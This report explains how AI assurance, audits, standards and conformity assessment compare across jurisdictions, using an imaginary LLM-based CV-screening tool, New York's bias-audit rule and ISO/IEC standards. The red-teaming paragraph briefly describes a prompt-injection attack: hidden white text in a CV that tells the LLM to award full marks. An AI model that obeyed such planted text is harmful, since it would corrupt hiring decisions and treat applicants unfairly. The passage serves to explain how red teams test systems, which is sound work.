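# Comparing AI Systems Across Jurisdictions: Assurance Techniques, Technical Standards and Conformity Assessment

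## What makes two assessments of AI systems comparable?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated expectations. Vendors pay for it to satisfy regulators and win customers, buyers ask for it before they sign, and some governments require it by law. Assurance as a service began in accounting. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a plan from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), adopts the five elements used in that field: a relationship between three parties (one responsible for what is assessed, one who assesses it and one who relies on the outcome), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. The criteria matter most for comparison, because two careful assessors who use different criteria can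 reach different conclusions and both be right.

An imaginary vendor sells a CV-screening tool to employers in the European Union, New York City and Singapore. The tool uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to read job applications and score each candidate from 0 to 100.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and for each race or ethnicity category that US employers report to the federal government, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category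 to get the impact ratio. If the tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

Suppose an assessor in the EU reads the vendor's technical documentation instead, and a testing company in Singapore runs the tool on CVs written for the test. The vendor now has three favourable reports, but it is not obvious that their findings are related.

### The parts of an assessment

The shared vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020). A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or general. The object of assessment is whatever the requirement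 applies to.

With AI, the object of assessment takes some work to define. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body divide an AI system into an organisation, a dataset, one or more models, software, hardware and the complete system, each with its own suitable kinds of assessment. A report on the CV tool's training data and a report on its vendor's management can both be sound but assess entirely different objects.

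An assessment then runs through a fixed series of steps, which ISO/IEC (2025) set out in a draft guide to assessment schemes (a scheme is the rulebook that names the objects, the requirements and the methodology):

1. Selection: the assessor settles what to examine and against which requirements, and plans the samples. For the CV tool that means a release, a rule and a pile of CVs.
2. Determination: the assessor gathers the evidence, by testing, inspecting, auditing or some mixture.
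3. Review and decision: someone checks that the evidence is suitable and adequate, and concludes whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements.
4. Attestation: the responsible body issues a statement of conformity, such as a certificate.
5. Surveillance: where the scheme provides for it, the body repeats some of the work at intervals so that the statement stays valid.

The test result from the second step covers only the items tested, whereas the statement of conformity in the fourth can cover the entire object. Someone has to judge that 2,000 CVs are enough to represent every CV the tool will process.

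Several everyday words have narrow meanings here.

| Activity | What it consists of | On the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by following a procedure | A laboratory runs 2,000 CVs and computes selection rates |
| Inspection | Examining the object against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | An expert reads the documentation and judges whether recruiters can overrule the tool |
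| Audit | Obtaining information and evaluating it objectively to see how far requirements are met | An auditor checks whether the vendor follows its own procedure for releasing updates |
| Certification | A third party's attestation about the object | A certification body issues a certificate for release 4.2 |
| Accreditation | A third party's attestation about an assessment body: its competence, impartiality and consistent operation | An accreditation body approves the laboratory, never the tool |

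In these terms, New York's "bias audit" is mostly a test, since its main part is a calculation by a set procedure. When a buyer sees two systems advertised as "audited", one audit may have been the calculation of a ratio and the other a review of office procedures.

Comparability also depends on who does the assessment. A first-party assessment comes from the provider, even if the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the system, such as an employer buying it or a consumer organisation. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. All three can test, and StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* lists the manufacturer, the buyer and the independent laboratory as possible testers. Only a third party can certify, and a provider's attestation about its own product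 is called a "declaration".

### Five conditions for comparing two results

Two assessment results can be compared directly when they concern the same version of the same object, apply the same requirement, use the same method, come from competent assessors and state the context of use. The CV tool example shows what happens when each of these conditions is missing.

Two assessments of an AI system may not be comparable if they examined different versions. The New York auditor might have examined the spring release, and the Singapore testers the autumn one, after the vendor had replaced the underlying LLM. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen LLMs as hiring screeners, giving each more than 24,000 paired postings to measure how differently it treated Black and White applicants. Among OpenAI's models, the gap favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023, favoured Black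 applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026. Competent assessors working in 2023 and 2024 would therefore have reported discrimination in opposite directions.

Models from the same provider can also produce different results. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Gemini's "fast" model gave an average rating of 62.5 for a fraud job, while its "slow" model gave 33.3. For a finance job, the two averages were only about two points apart, so an assessor who tested only finance CVs would have seen no reason to record which model was used.

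A requirement written for one jurisdiction may not produce a useful comparison in another. New York's rule uses American racial and ethnic categories. Singapore's official statistics sort residents into Chinese, Malay, Indian and other, but the US form would count nearly all of them as Asian. A Singaporean assessor could therefore follow New York's rule exactly and have almost no groups to compare. Even the remaining groups might be left out, because the auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as CIO Dive reported.

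Two assessments can follow the same rule and still use different methods. *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, explains that the impact ratio uses either selection rates or scoring rates, as applicable, and that a scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and the top 100 scores go to 60 men and 40 women. An employer who uses the tool to shortlist 100 people has selection rates of 12% for men and 8% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. If 260 men and 240 women score above the median, the scoring rates are 52% and 48%, and the impact ratio for the same tool and candidates is 0.92.

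ISO/IEC describe a trade-off between flexibility and consistency that applies to scheme design in general. General rules make a scheme flexible, but they leave choices to the assessment bodies, so assessments under the same scheme can differ significantly. Very detailed rules give consistent results but make the scheme narrow.

ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires an auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement, with no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, no job with the vendor or the employer, and no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These rules secure the auditor's independence but do not require competence in statistics, which an accreditation body would check. If an accredited laboratory in Singapore and an unaccredited auditor in New York reach different results, the reader cannot tell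 whether the tool differed or an assessor made a mistake.

Two assessments are comparable only if they assume a similar context of use, a condition people easily forget. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the EU work on methods for evaluating advanced AI, gives the example of two employers using a hiring tool. A hospital short of nurses wants to find every suitable candidate, so it cares about recall (the share of good candidates the tool finds). A bank with 9,000 applicants for 30 places cares more about precision (the share of the tool's picks who are good). A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft on AI systems, therefore suggests that a certificate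 can name the intended users and uses as well as excluded uses, including geographical or demographic limits.

### Agreement, correctness and reach

Even when all five conditions hold, two results can differ by chance, or they can agree and both be wrong. Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for the first problem.

Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same assessor repeats the same assessment under the same conditions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when different assessors assess the same object against the same requirement. For reproducibility, the JCGM allows the locations, operators, measuring systems and even the measurement procedure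 to change, and advises stating what changed and what did not.

The international standard for such studies, ISO 5725, puts the two in one model, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) restates. The result of trial *j* in laboratory *i* is

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + L<sub>i</sub> + E<sub>ij</sub>

where μ is the general mean, L<sub>i</sub> is the laboratory's own deviation, with variance σ<sub>L</sub>², and E<sub>ij</sub> is the scatter between repeated trials, with variance σ<sub>r</sub>². Reproducibility variance is the sum of the two:

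σ<sub>R</sub>² = σ<sub>L</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>²

Put invented numbers on the CV tool. Repeated measurements of the impact ratio in one laboratory scatter with a standard deviation of 0.03, and laboratories differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.04. The reproducibility standard deviation is then 0.05, and the difference between single results from two laboratories has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If New York reports 0.86 and Singapore 0.80 for the same release, that is no evidence of anything. (Some industrial studies use "reproducibility" for the between-laboratory part alone, so a reader has to check which figure a report gives.)

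The formula does not establish that μ is correct. That depends on validity, which is whether an assessment measures the property it claims to measure. Transferability is whether the result still holds for another population, language, legal setting or system version. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak in both respects. They may pick up test-taking artefacts, miss the abstract concept they are meant to capture, or generalise poorly to real use.

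An assessment can have some of these properties without the others. One auditor with one script may get 0.86 every time, while a second auditor, who made different choices about small groups, gets 0.79 every time. Each auditor's result is repeatable, but the assessment is not reproducible. Under the ISO 5725 definition, an assessment cannot be reproducible without being repeatable, because the reproducibility variance σ<sub>R</sub>² includes the repeatability variance σ<sub>r</sub>². A tool that ranked candidates at random would get an impact ratio close to 1 from every laboratory, given enough CVs. That result would be a valid measure of equal selection rates but worthless as evidence that the tool hires well. Panels of experienced recruiters reading rejected applications might measure hiring quality validly on average, yet disagree with each other so much that any single panel's verdict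 is unreliable. A finding that is reproducible and valid for English-language CVs in New York may also not hold for applicants in Singapore.

### Why AI strains the system

ISO and IEC built their first vocabulary around product certification for traditional manufactured goods. Tests on a few kettles from a production line show how the other kettles will perform, in any kitchen and a year later. Test results for an LLM-based tool don't reliably carry over from one instance, setting or date to another.

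An LLM's outputs can vary between runs. Evaluators can set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that other sources of variation remain, such as the way a provider batches requests. Different providers may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek's slow model rated the fraud job at 58.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so whether a rating met a cut-off of 60 could depend on the run. Copilot's fast model showed no spread on the same job, but this consistency does not establish that its rating was correct.

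An AI system's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that AI is often one component of a larger system of people and technology. If one recruiter reads every CV the software rejects and another reads none of them, they are in effect running different systems, even though the software is the same.

A vendor may update a model after it has been assessed. ISO/IEC advise scheme owners to set how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment, but there is no obvious limit for an LLM. The 2024 ISO/IEC working draft for AI systems has a note under its heading on patches and updates: "Not sure how to tackle this." *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows a later draft from August 2026 that is open for public comment until 3 November, so scheme owners still lack a finished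 international guide.

The lack of agreed measures may be the most serious problem. That same working draft listed 25 properties a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability, but left the columns for controls, assessment methods and reference standards empty. Kuch and Kirmes, writing from the accreditor's perspective, say that the procedures for certification largely exist, but that assessors have no standard measure of bias in a dataset and no agreed threshold at which a model counts as robust. Testing practice is also young. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

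For complex models, Kuch and Kirmes would rely on indirect evidence, especially certification of how the organisation manages its AI. This is a reasonable stopgap, since a well-run vendor can monitor what its tool does and restrict where customers use it. But it is a poor basis for comparing tools, because two vendors could hold the same certificate and ship tools with very different impact ratios. Some participants in the ISO/IEC drafting objected that under such a management system, an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and may aim lower than others would accept.

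### Ranking systems and reusing results

People who want "comparable" assessments usually want one of two things, and the conditions apply differently to each.

An employer choosing between three CV tools wants a ranking. The tools differ by design, so the tests must hold the CVs, the job and the scoring rules constant, and measurement error must be smaller than the gaps between the tools. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria and graders, but need not always prompt every model identically. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Testing the tools as supplied may therefore produce a different ranking from testing each at its best. An employer who will use each tool as supplied should test it that way, while one with engineers to tune it might prefer to compare each tool's best performance.

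Tailoring assessments to individual organisations makes it harder to rank AI systems. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for building tests around an organisation's own goals, and this tailoring is its main advantage. It should help a hospital decide whether a tool suits its needs, but the result would be very hard to compare with a bank's tailored assessment of a rival product.

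The vendor, by contrast, wants to avoid paying for the same assessment three times. For this purpose, the assessed system must be identical, down to the version. The authorities don't need a common scale, because the second one only has to know whether the first assessment covers its requirement and whether to trust the body that did it. Accreditation exists partly to supply that trust across borders. The methods don't need to match either, as long as the second authority accepts the first assessment's method as good enough. A New York audit could therefore spare the vendor part of a Singaporean assessment, such as the part on selection rates by sex, even if it were useless for ranking tools in Singapore.

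An assessment result is more useful when it is reported with the conditions under which it holds. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a signed, dated, machine-readable certificate, modelled on those for calibrated instruments, that lists the method, the score, its uncertainty and the period for which it is valid. Suppose a New York auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.84 with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.90. An authority that requires at least 0.75 can accept this result as it stands, but one that requires at least 0.80 has to look further because the interval extends below 0.80.

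## What can each assurance technique establish?

An assessor can gather evidence about the CV-screening tool in many ways, from a workshop with the vendor's staff to a mathematical proof. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides these techniques into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, while risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do.

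Suppose a compliance assessor checks whether the CV tool's vendor tests every release before shipping it. Another assessor can check the same thing at a rival vendor, and the two results will be comparable. A risk assessor might instead ask what could go wrong when a hospital uses the tool to hire nurses, and discover that it marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. A checklist might not have covered this, but a different risk assessor who spent the week on data protection might also have missed it. CDEI considers independent third parties essential to compliance assurance but optional in risk assurance, which relies more on good judgement.

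Fixing the groups and formula for a bias audit makes its ratios easier to compare, but the audit can then miss other biases. CDEI put bias audits in the risk family, but New York later fixed both the groups and the formula, so its version mostly belongs to the compliance family. In an imaginary case in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a company asks an auditor to examine its CV-sifting model. The auditor finds that the model favours candidates who live in a certain area, which may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. New York's calculation doesn't involve addresses, age or disability, so an auditor who did only what the rule requires would have had no reason to check for this pattern.

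CDEI suggests using compliance assurance for basic quality and safety problems that recur in many settings, and impact assessments for problems specific to one setting. A buyer could then compare vendors on the compliance results and use a risk assessment to decide whether the best of them suits its own purposes.

### Eight techniques

In the table, "queries" means that the assessor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs.

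| Technique | Input | Procedure | Output | Access needed | Comparable between systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Plans for the system, staff knowledge | Workshops and questionnaires, then scoring | List of risks and remedies | Staff, documents | Rarely: each team chooses its own risks and scales |
| Impact assessment | Planned use, people it may affect | Questionnaire on effects on rights, equality or the environment | Report on expected effects | Staff, documents | In part, if both use the same questionnaire |
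| Performance testing | Cases with known answers | Run the system and score it | Rates, such as accuracy | Queries | Yes, with the same cases, scoring and settings |
| Bias audit | Decisions or test inputs, with group labels | Compare results between groups | Ratios or gaps | Queries or decision records | Yes, with the same groups, measure and kind of applicants |
| Red teaming | Attack goals, a definition of success | Try to provoke failures | Examples of failure, sometimes a success rate | Queries at least | Only rates, and only under strict conditions |
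| Compliance audit | A rule and the organisation's records | Check practice against each clause | List of gaps | Documents, staff | On whether each meets the rule, not on how well it performs |
| Formal verification | A model and an exactly stated property | Search for a proof or a counterexample | Proof, counterexample or no answer | Model internals | Yes, for an identical property |
| Assurance case | Evidence from other techniques | Argue from evidence to a claim | Structured argument | Whatever the evidence requires | Rarely as a whole, sometimes claim by claim |

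Risk assessment scores can be less comparable than they look. In the UK government's example, an online education company collects staff concerns through workshops and questionnaires, and its internal auditors quantify the risks. If the CV tool's vendor used this method and scored its discrimination risk at 8 out of 25, while a rival scored its own at 12, the rival's tool might be worse, or its staff might be more worried about the risk.

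Performance testing gives firmer numbers, but only for cases like those tested. If the CV tool picks out 360 of 400 suitable applicants, its recall is 90%, plus or minus about three percentage points, for applicants who resemble those 400. A score of 91% for a rival tool on the same CVs would not be enough to show that the rival is better.

In red teaming, people or other AI models attack the system to see what goes wrong. A red team might hide white text in a CV that tells the LLM to award full marks. If the trick works once, the team has established that the weakness exists, but 500 failed tricks would establish much less, because an attacker could think of another. Developers often turn such results into an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, and use it to compare systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions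 for such comparisons. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they don't if one team counts any rise in a CV's score as a success and another counts only full marks. Each rate must also be a valid measurement, so the method of judging success has to be accurate enough.

Formal verification is the only technique in the table that can cover every input in a stated range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how verification tools work and how much progress they have made. Each tool receives a neural network, a property in a standard format and a time limit. A typical property is that altering an image by less than a set amount will not change the label the network gives it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted inputs.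 If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

These verification tools can't yet handle the kind of model inside the CV tool. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), whereas LLMs usually have billions. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, used models cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. In the benchmark on sentences, a language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verified only a small classifier that took those numbers as input. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A proof is also only as useful as the property it proves, and nobody knows how to express "picks good nurses" as a range of numbers.

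An assurance case combines the results of other techniques. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The top claim might be that the CV tool is fair enough for shortlisting nurses at one hospital. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the impact ratio for women is above 0.8 and that a recruiter reads every rejected CV. Test reports and logs would support these narrower claims. If the logs are unreliable, a reader can see which claims depend on them.

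Two vendors' assurance cases will rarely match claim for claim, but a single case can contain a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an argument that a system misclassifies no more often than a human baseline, at 95% confidence. It also lists the looser argument that system X is safe because it is similar to system Y, which is safe. This argument requires showing that differences in scope or data don't distort the comparison, which is hard with LLMs. The racial gap in OpenAI's models changed direction between 2023 and 2024, even though a vendor could easily have described the newer model as similar to the older one.

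### What the assessor can see

How strong a conclusion a technique can support depends on the assessor's access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access only lets the assessor query the system. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the assessor examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, details of how customers use the system and the developer's own test results.

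*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. This access lets an assessor test situations that have not yet arisen in use, and repeat the same test after the developer redesigns the model. Queries to the CV tool could support the conclusion that women had an impact ratio of 0.86 on a particular set of 2,000 CVs, but they would reveal little about why. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

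Black-box results match how a system would behave in practice only if the assessor queries the configuration that customers use. A vendor could give the assessor the right model but with different instructions or filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far in claiming that the match is guaranteed.

Documents and interviews help answer questions that queries can't. A written procedure shows that the vendor intends to test each release, and the release records may show whether it did so last month. Staff can explain what happens when the procedure conflicts with a deadline. But people forget, and they have reasons to present their own work well. An assessor who has only documents and interviews must also rely on the vendor's figures for every selection rate.

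Access to model internals helps an assessor find the causes of a model's behaviour. An assessor could look for signs that the LLM infers an applicant's sex from a CV without a name, or retrain the model briefly to see whether it has a harmful ability that ordinary queries don't reveal. Vendors may fear theft, so Casper and colleagues discuss arrangements that let assessors run any analysis without being able to copy the model. Access can also be partial, or "grey-box". According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the auditors of pymetrics' candidate-screening software had this kind of access, and the company cooperated with them.

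*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI, matches the wording of auditors' conclusions to the access they had. After a few weeks of queries and a limited look at internal information, auditors could report that they had found no evidence of a specific dangerous ability in that time, but they would be accepting much of what the company told them without verifying it. After months with grey-box access, internal records and interviews across several departments, they could report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. This would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them. Two higher levels of audit, with full access and continuous monitoring, are meant to detect such deception.

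### One emotion-recognition system, assessed twice

RIOT is an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face, and the plot of a film changes with the emotion the software detects. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify the software from its documentation. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor describes the system and its boundaries, then decides which dimensions are risky enough to need a closer look. For each of those, the assessor sets objectives and criteria and reviews the measures in place. Finally, the assessor weighs any conflicts between dimensions.

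The team rated four dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. It judged that the software could be certifiable for reliability with better documentation and testing, but not for fairness, because the developers had not defined metrics or groups to compare. The developers had long since moved on, so the team filled gaps in the documents with assumptions. It also noted that the catalogue doesn't explain how to answer its questions, so two assessors could easily answer them differently.

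For a second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the model so that they could test and change it. The rebuilt model classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, which is well above chance for four emotions. But its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when blind guessing would give 25%. The team also measured entropy, which is −Σ *p* ln *p* over the probabilities *p* that the model gives to the four emotions. It was 1.38, and the maximum, for a model that gives each emotion 25%, is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model was close to undecided about almost every face, and the team had not learned this from the documents. (The original model may have behaved somewhat differently from the rebuilt one.)

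The team then enlarged the network, added a third collection of photographs and used software to label the faces by gender, race and age. The new model classified 68.19% of test images correctly, above the assessment's minimum of 60%. Its confidence rose to 78.7%, and its entropy fell to 0.53.

These figures may overstate the improvement. The old model's accuracy comes from two collections of photographs and the new model's from three, with the number of calm faces cut by half, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A model with 78.7% confidence but 68.19% accuracy is also probably overconfident, which is itself a reliability problem.

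On fairness, the team found a gap of 3.56 percentage points between female and male faces and gaps of up to 7.85 points between racial groups, and considered both acceptable. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.61% for older people. The team could not find more photographs of people over 70 and reasoned that they were not the installation's main audience, so it recorded the gap as a known limitation and passed the system. That decision is defensible for an art installation, but a care home could not rely on the same result. The team warned that the gap would need to be fixed before the system was put to other uses.

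Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. This did not establish conformity with the EU's AI Act, which classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The Act requires a separate assessment procedure, which ends in an EU declaration of conformity.

The catalogue is not a harmonised standard either. Harmonised standards are European standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The harmonised standards for the AI Act were still incomplete when the team wrote. A provider would also have needed a quality management system, full technical documentation and a system for monitoring the product after sale.

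### A third-party process, tried on two systems

Autischer and colleagues assessed a model they had built themselves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process designed for outsiders, with five requirements. The process must examine both how people built a system and what resulted. It must cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects. It must give assessors clear instructions and lead to concrete recommendations. There must also be evidence that the process is usable and effective.

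The prototype consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grading matrix and a template for the final report. The matrix has 41 categories, from the system's purpose to its monitoring. Assessors grade each category once for process and once for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system as a whole then gets a rating from 1 to 4.

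The worst grade determines the rating. A single "lagging" grade limits the whole system to a 2, and if assessors lack the access to grade even one category, the system gets a 1. So a vendor can't hide a serious fault behind a good average. But the rating is little use for ranking systems, since one with a single "lagging" grade and one with 82 of them would both get a 2.

The team tried the process on two systems. At a large private firm, it interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. At a public agency, it interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the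 tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users. At the agency, one user wanted to know what effect the housing tool was having but had no way to find out.

Six practitioners then judged the process. The team found them through its own contacts and those contacts' referrals. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers in the car industry and one was a director at a non-profit. They heard a short presentation and answered questions, but did not carry out an assessment. Most found the process sound and thought professionals could learn it easily. One repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

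Three of the six also expected errors, partly because assessors might judge the same facts differently. Kim and colleagues did not report whether a second team graded either system independently, so it is unknown whether the ratings are reproducible. They also did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that the outcome grades depend on. Under their rules, both systems would have received a 1, for inadequate access.

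## What do AI standards specify, and what do they leave open?

Kim and colleagues wrote their own grading matrix, and Fraunhofer wrote its own questionnaire. Assessors who each write their own criteria can't easily compare results, so they need a standard they all accept. The main international source of AI standards is SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Its standards differ widely in what they specify, so the meaning of "conforms to an ISO standard" depends on the standard.

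| What the standard fixes | Example | What conformity shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | ISO/IEC 22989 | The assessor uses words in the agreed sense | Everything about the system |
| Organisational processes | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation runs certain processes | Its objectives, its tolerance for risk, how well its tools work |
| Measurement methods | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | The laboratory calculated a figure in a set way | Which figure matters, and how good is good enough |
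| Performance levels | An imaginary rule that a CV tool must find 90% of suitable applicants in a set test | The system reached the level | How far above the level it is, and whether the level is sensible |

Only standards for measurement methods and performance levels can produce directly comparable results about AI systems. Two laboratories that apply the same method to the same data get figures in the same unit, so a buyer can compare one tool's figure with another's. A performance level sets the figure a system must reach, so a pass or fail means the same for every system. Vocabulary standards prevent misunderstandings but produce no findings, and process standards produce findings about the organisation.

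The value of a performance level depends on the method used to test it. If the 90% rule did not specify the test, one laboratory could use CVs that any tool would sort correctly, while another used harder ones, such as those from career changers with unusual job titles. A pass also hides differences between tools, since those that find 91% and 99% of suitable applicants both pass. SC 42 has mostly left it to others to set performance levels, whereas China has set numerical pass marks for generative AI services.

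Even the vocabulary is unfinished. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system so broadly that the term covers both an LLM and a program built from handwritten rules. The standard dates from 2022, and an amendment on generative AI from ISO/IEC (2025) is still unpublished. SC 42's standards also define "risk" inconsistently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the committee's guide to testing defines it as the probability and severity of a negative event. The chance that the CV tool will find more nurses than expected is therefore a risk only under ISO/IEC 42001.

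### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation manages its AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size.

If the CV tool's vendor wants a certificate, it starts by working out its role, the laws that apply to it and what customers, job applicants and regulators expect. It decides which of these expectations its management system will address and records the scope of that management system. Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system.

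Next, the vendor sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It assesses each risk's possible consequences for the company, individuals and society and, where applicable, its likelihood. For risks that need treatment, it chooses controls, such as a bias test before each release, and compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A. The vendor may leave out a listed control or add one of its own, but it must justify its choices in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

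The vendor must also assess the tool's possible effects on people and society. Once the system is running, the vendor monitors it, carries out internal audits, holds management reviews and corrects any problems. The guidance in the ISO/IEC (2023) final draft covers topics as specific as the origin of data, event logs and the communication of incidents.

A certification body, which is covered by its own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, then audits the vendor. Its certificate attests that the management system meets these requirements within the recorded scope, but not that the CV tool picks good candidates or treats women fairly.

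Two certified vendors can set very different criteria. One might treat any impact ratio below 0.9 as unacceptable and promise to test every release. Another might be concerned only about ratios below 0.7 and promise one test a year. Both can document their criteria, apply them consistently and get management's approval. If the stricter vendor skipped two of twelve tests while the other ran its one test, the stricter vendor could even get the worse audit report, because it broke its own rule.

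The objectives can differ too. The final draft lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety and environmental impact, but the list is informative, not binding, so an organisation need not adopt all of them. ISO/IEC do require a risk assessment process whose repeated use "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement makes the vendor's March and September assessments comparable with each other, but each organisation designs its own process, so the vendor and its rival may still use different scales.

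The standard lets vendors set their own risk criteria because it has to suit a hospital, a bank and a two-person firm, and one tolerance for error would be wrong for most of them. A vendor still can't set criteria that ignore the law when its policy promises to obey it. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for managing bias and follows a procedure. To learn more, a buyer has to ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk criteria. The scope is worth checking first, since a certificate can cover one part of a company and leave out the team that builds the CV tool.

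ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) adds guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers when to carry one out, who should be responsible and how to record the results, with an example template. The record includes unintended uses, the people affected, and the geographical area and languages of deployment. An employer in Singapore could see from such a record whether the vendor had considered Singaporean applicants. The guidance also covers thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses, but each organisation sets its own, so vendors may differ on whether CV screening is sensitive.

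### Certify the organisation, the system or both?

By June 2024, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was well under way, and ISO/IEC (2024) had circulated a proposal for guidance on certifying AI systems themselves, a project that became ISO/IEC 42007. According to the proposal, management system certification assesses how an organisation manages AI, while product certification assesses a specific AI system.

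The 2024 working draft of 42007 suggested certifying both an AI system and the organisation behind it, under the name "joint certification". According to an ISO/IEC drafting note, supporters thought this combination gave the strongest grounds for trust. Others argued that the idea was not new, since many product schemes already examine the maker's management system, and that a new label would only confuse the market. The drafters answered that an ordinary product scheme may simply accept the maker's management certificate, whereas a joint scheme would examine the organisation's controls much more closely while evaluating the product.

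Some participants objected that an organisation sets its own objectives, so they rejected any reliance on management systems and wanted to certify the AI system alone. Another group thought 42001 was too prominent in the draft, given the EU's AI Act and the harmonised standards requested for it. This group also thought joint certification would make the framework less flexible.

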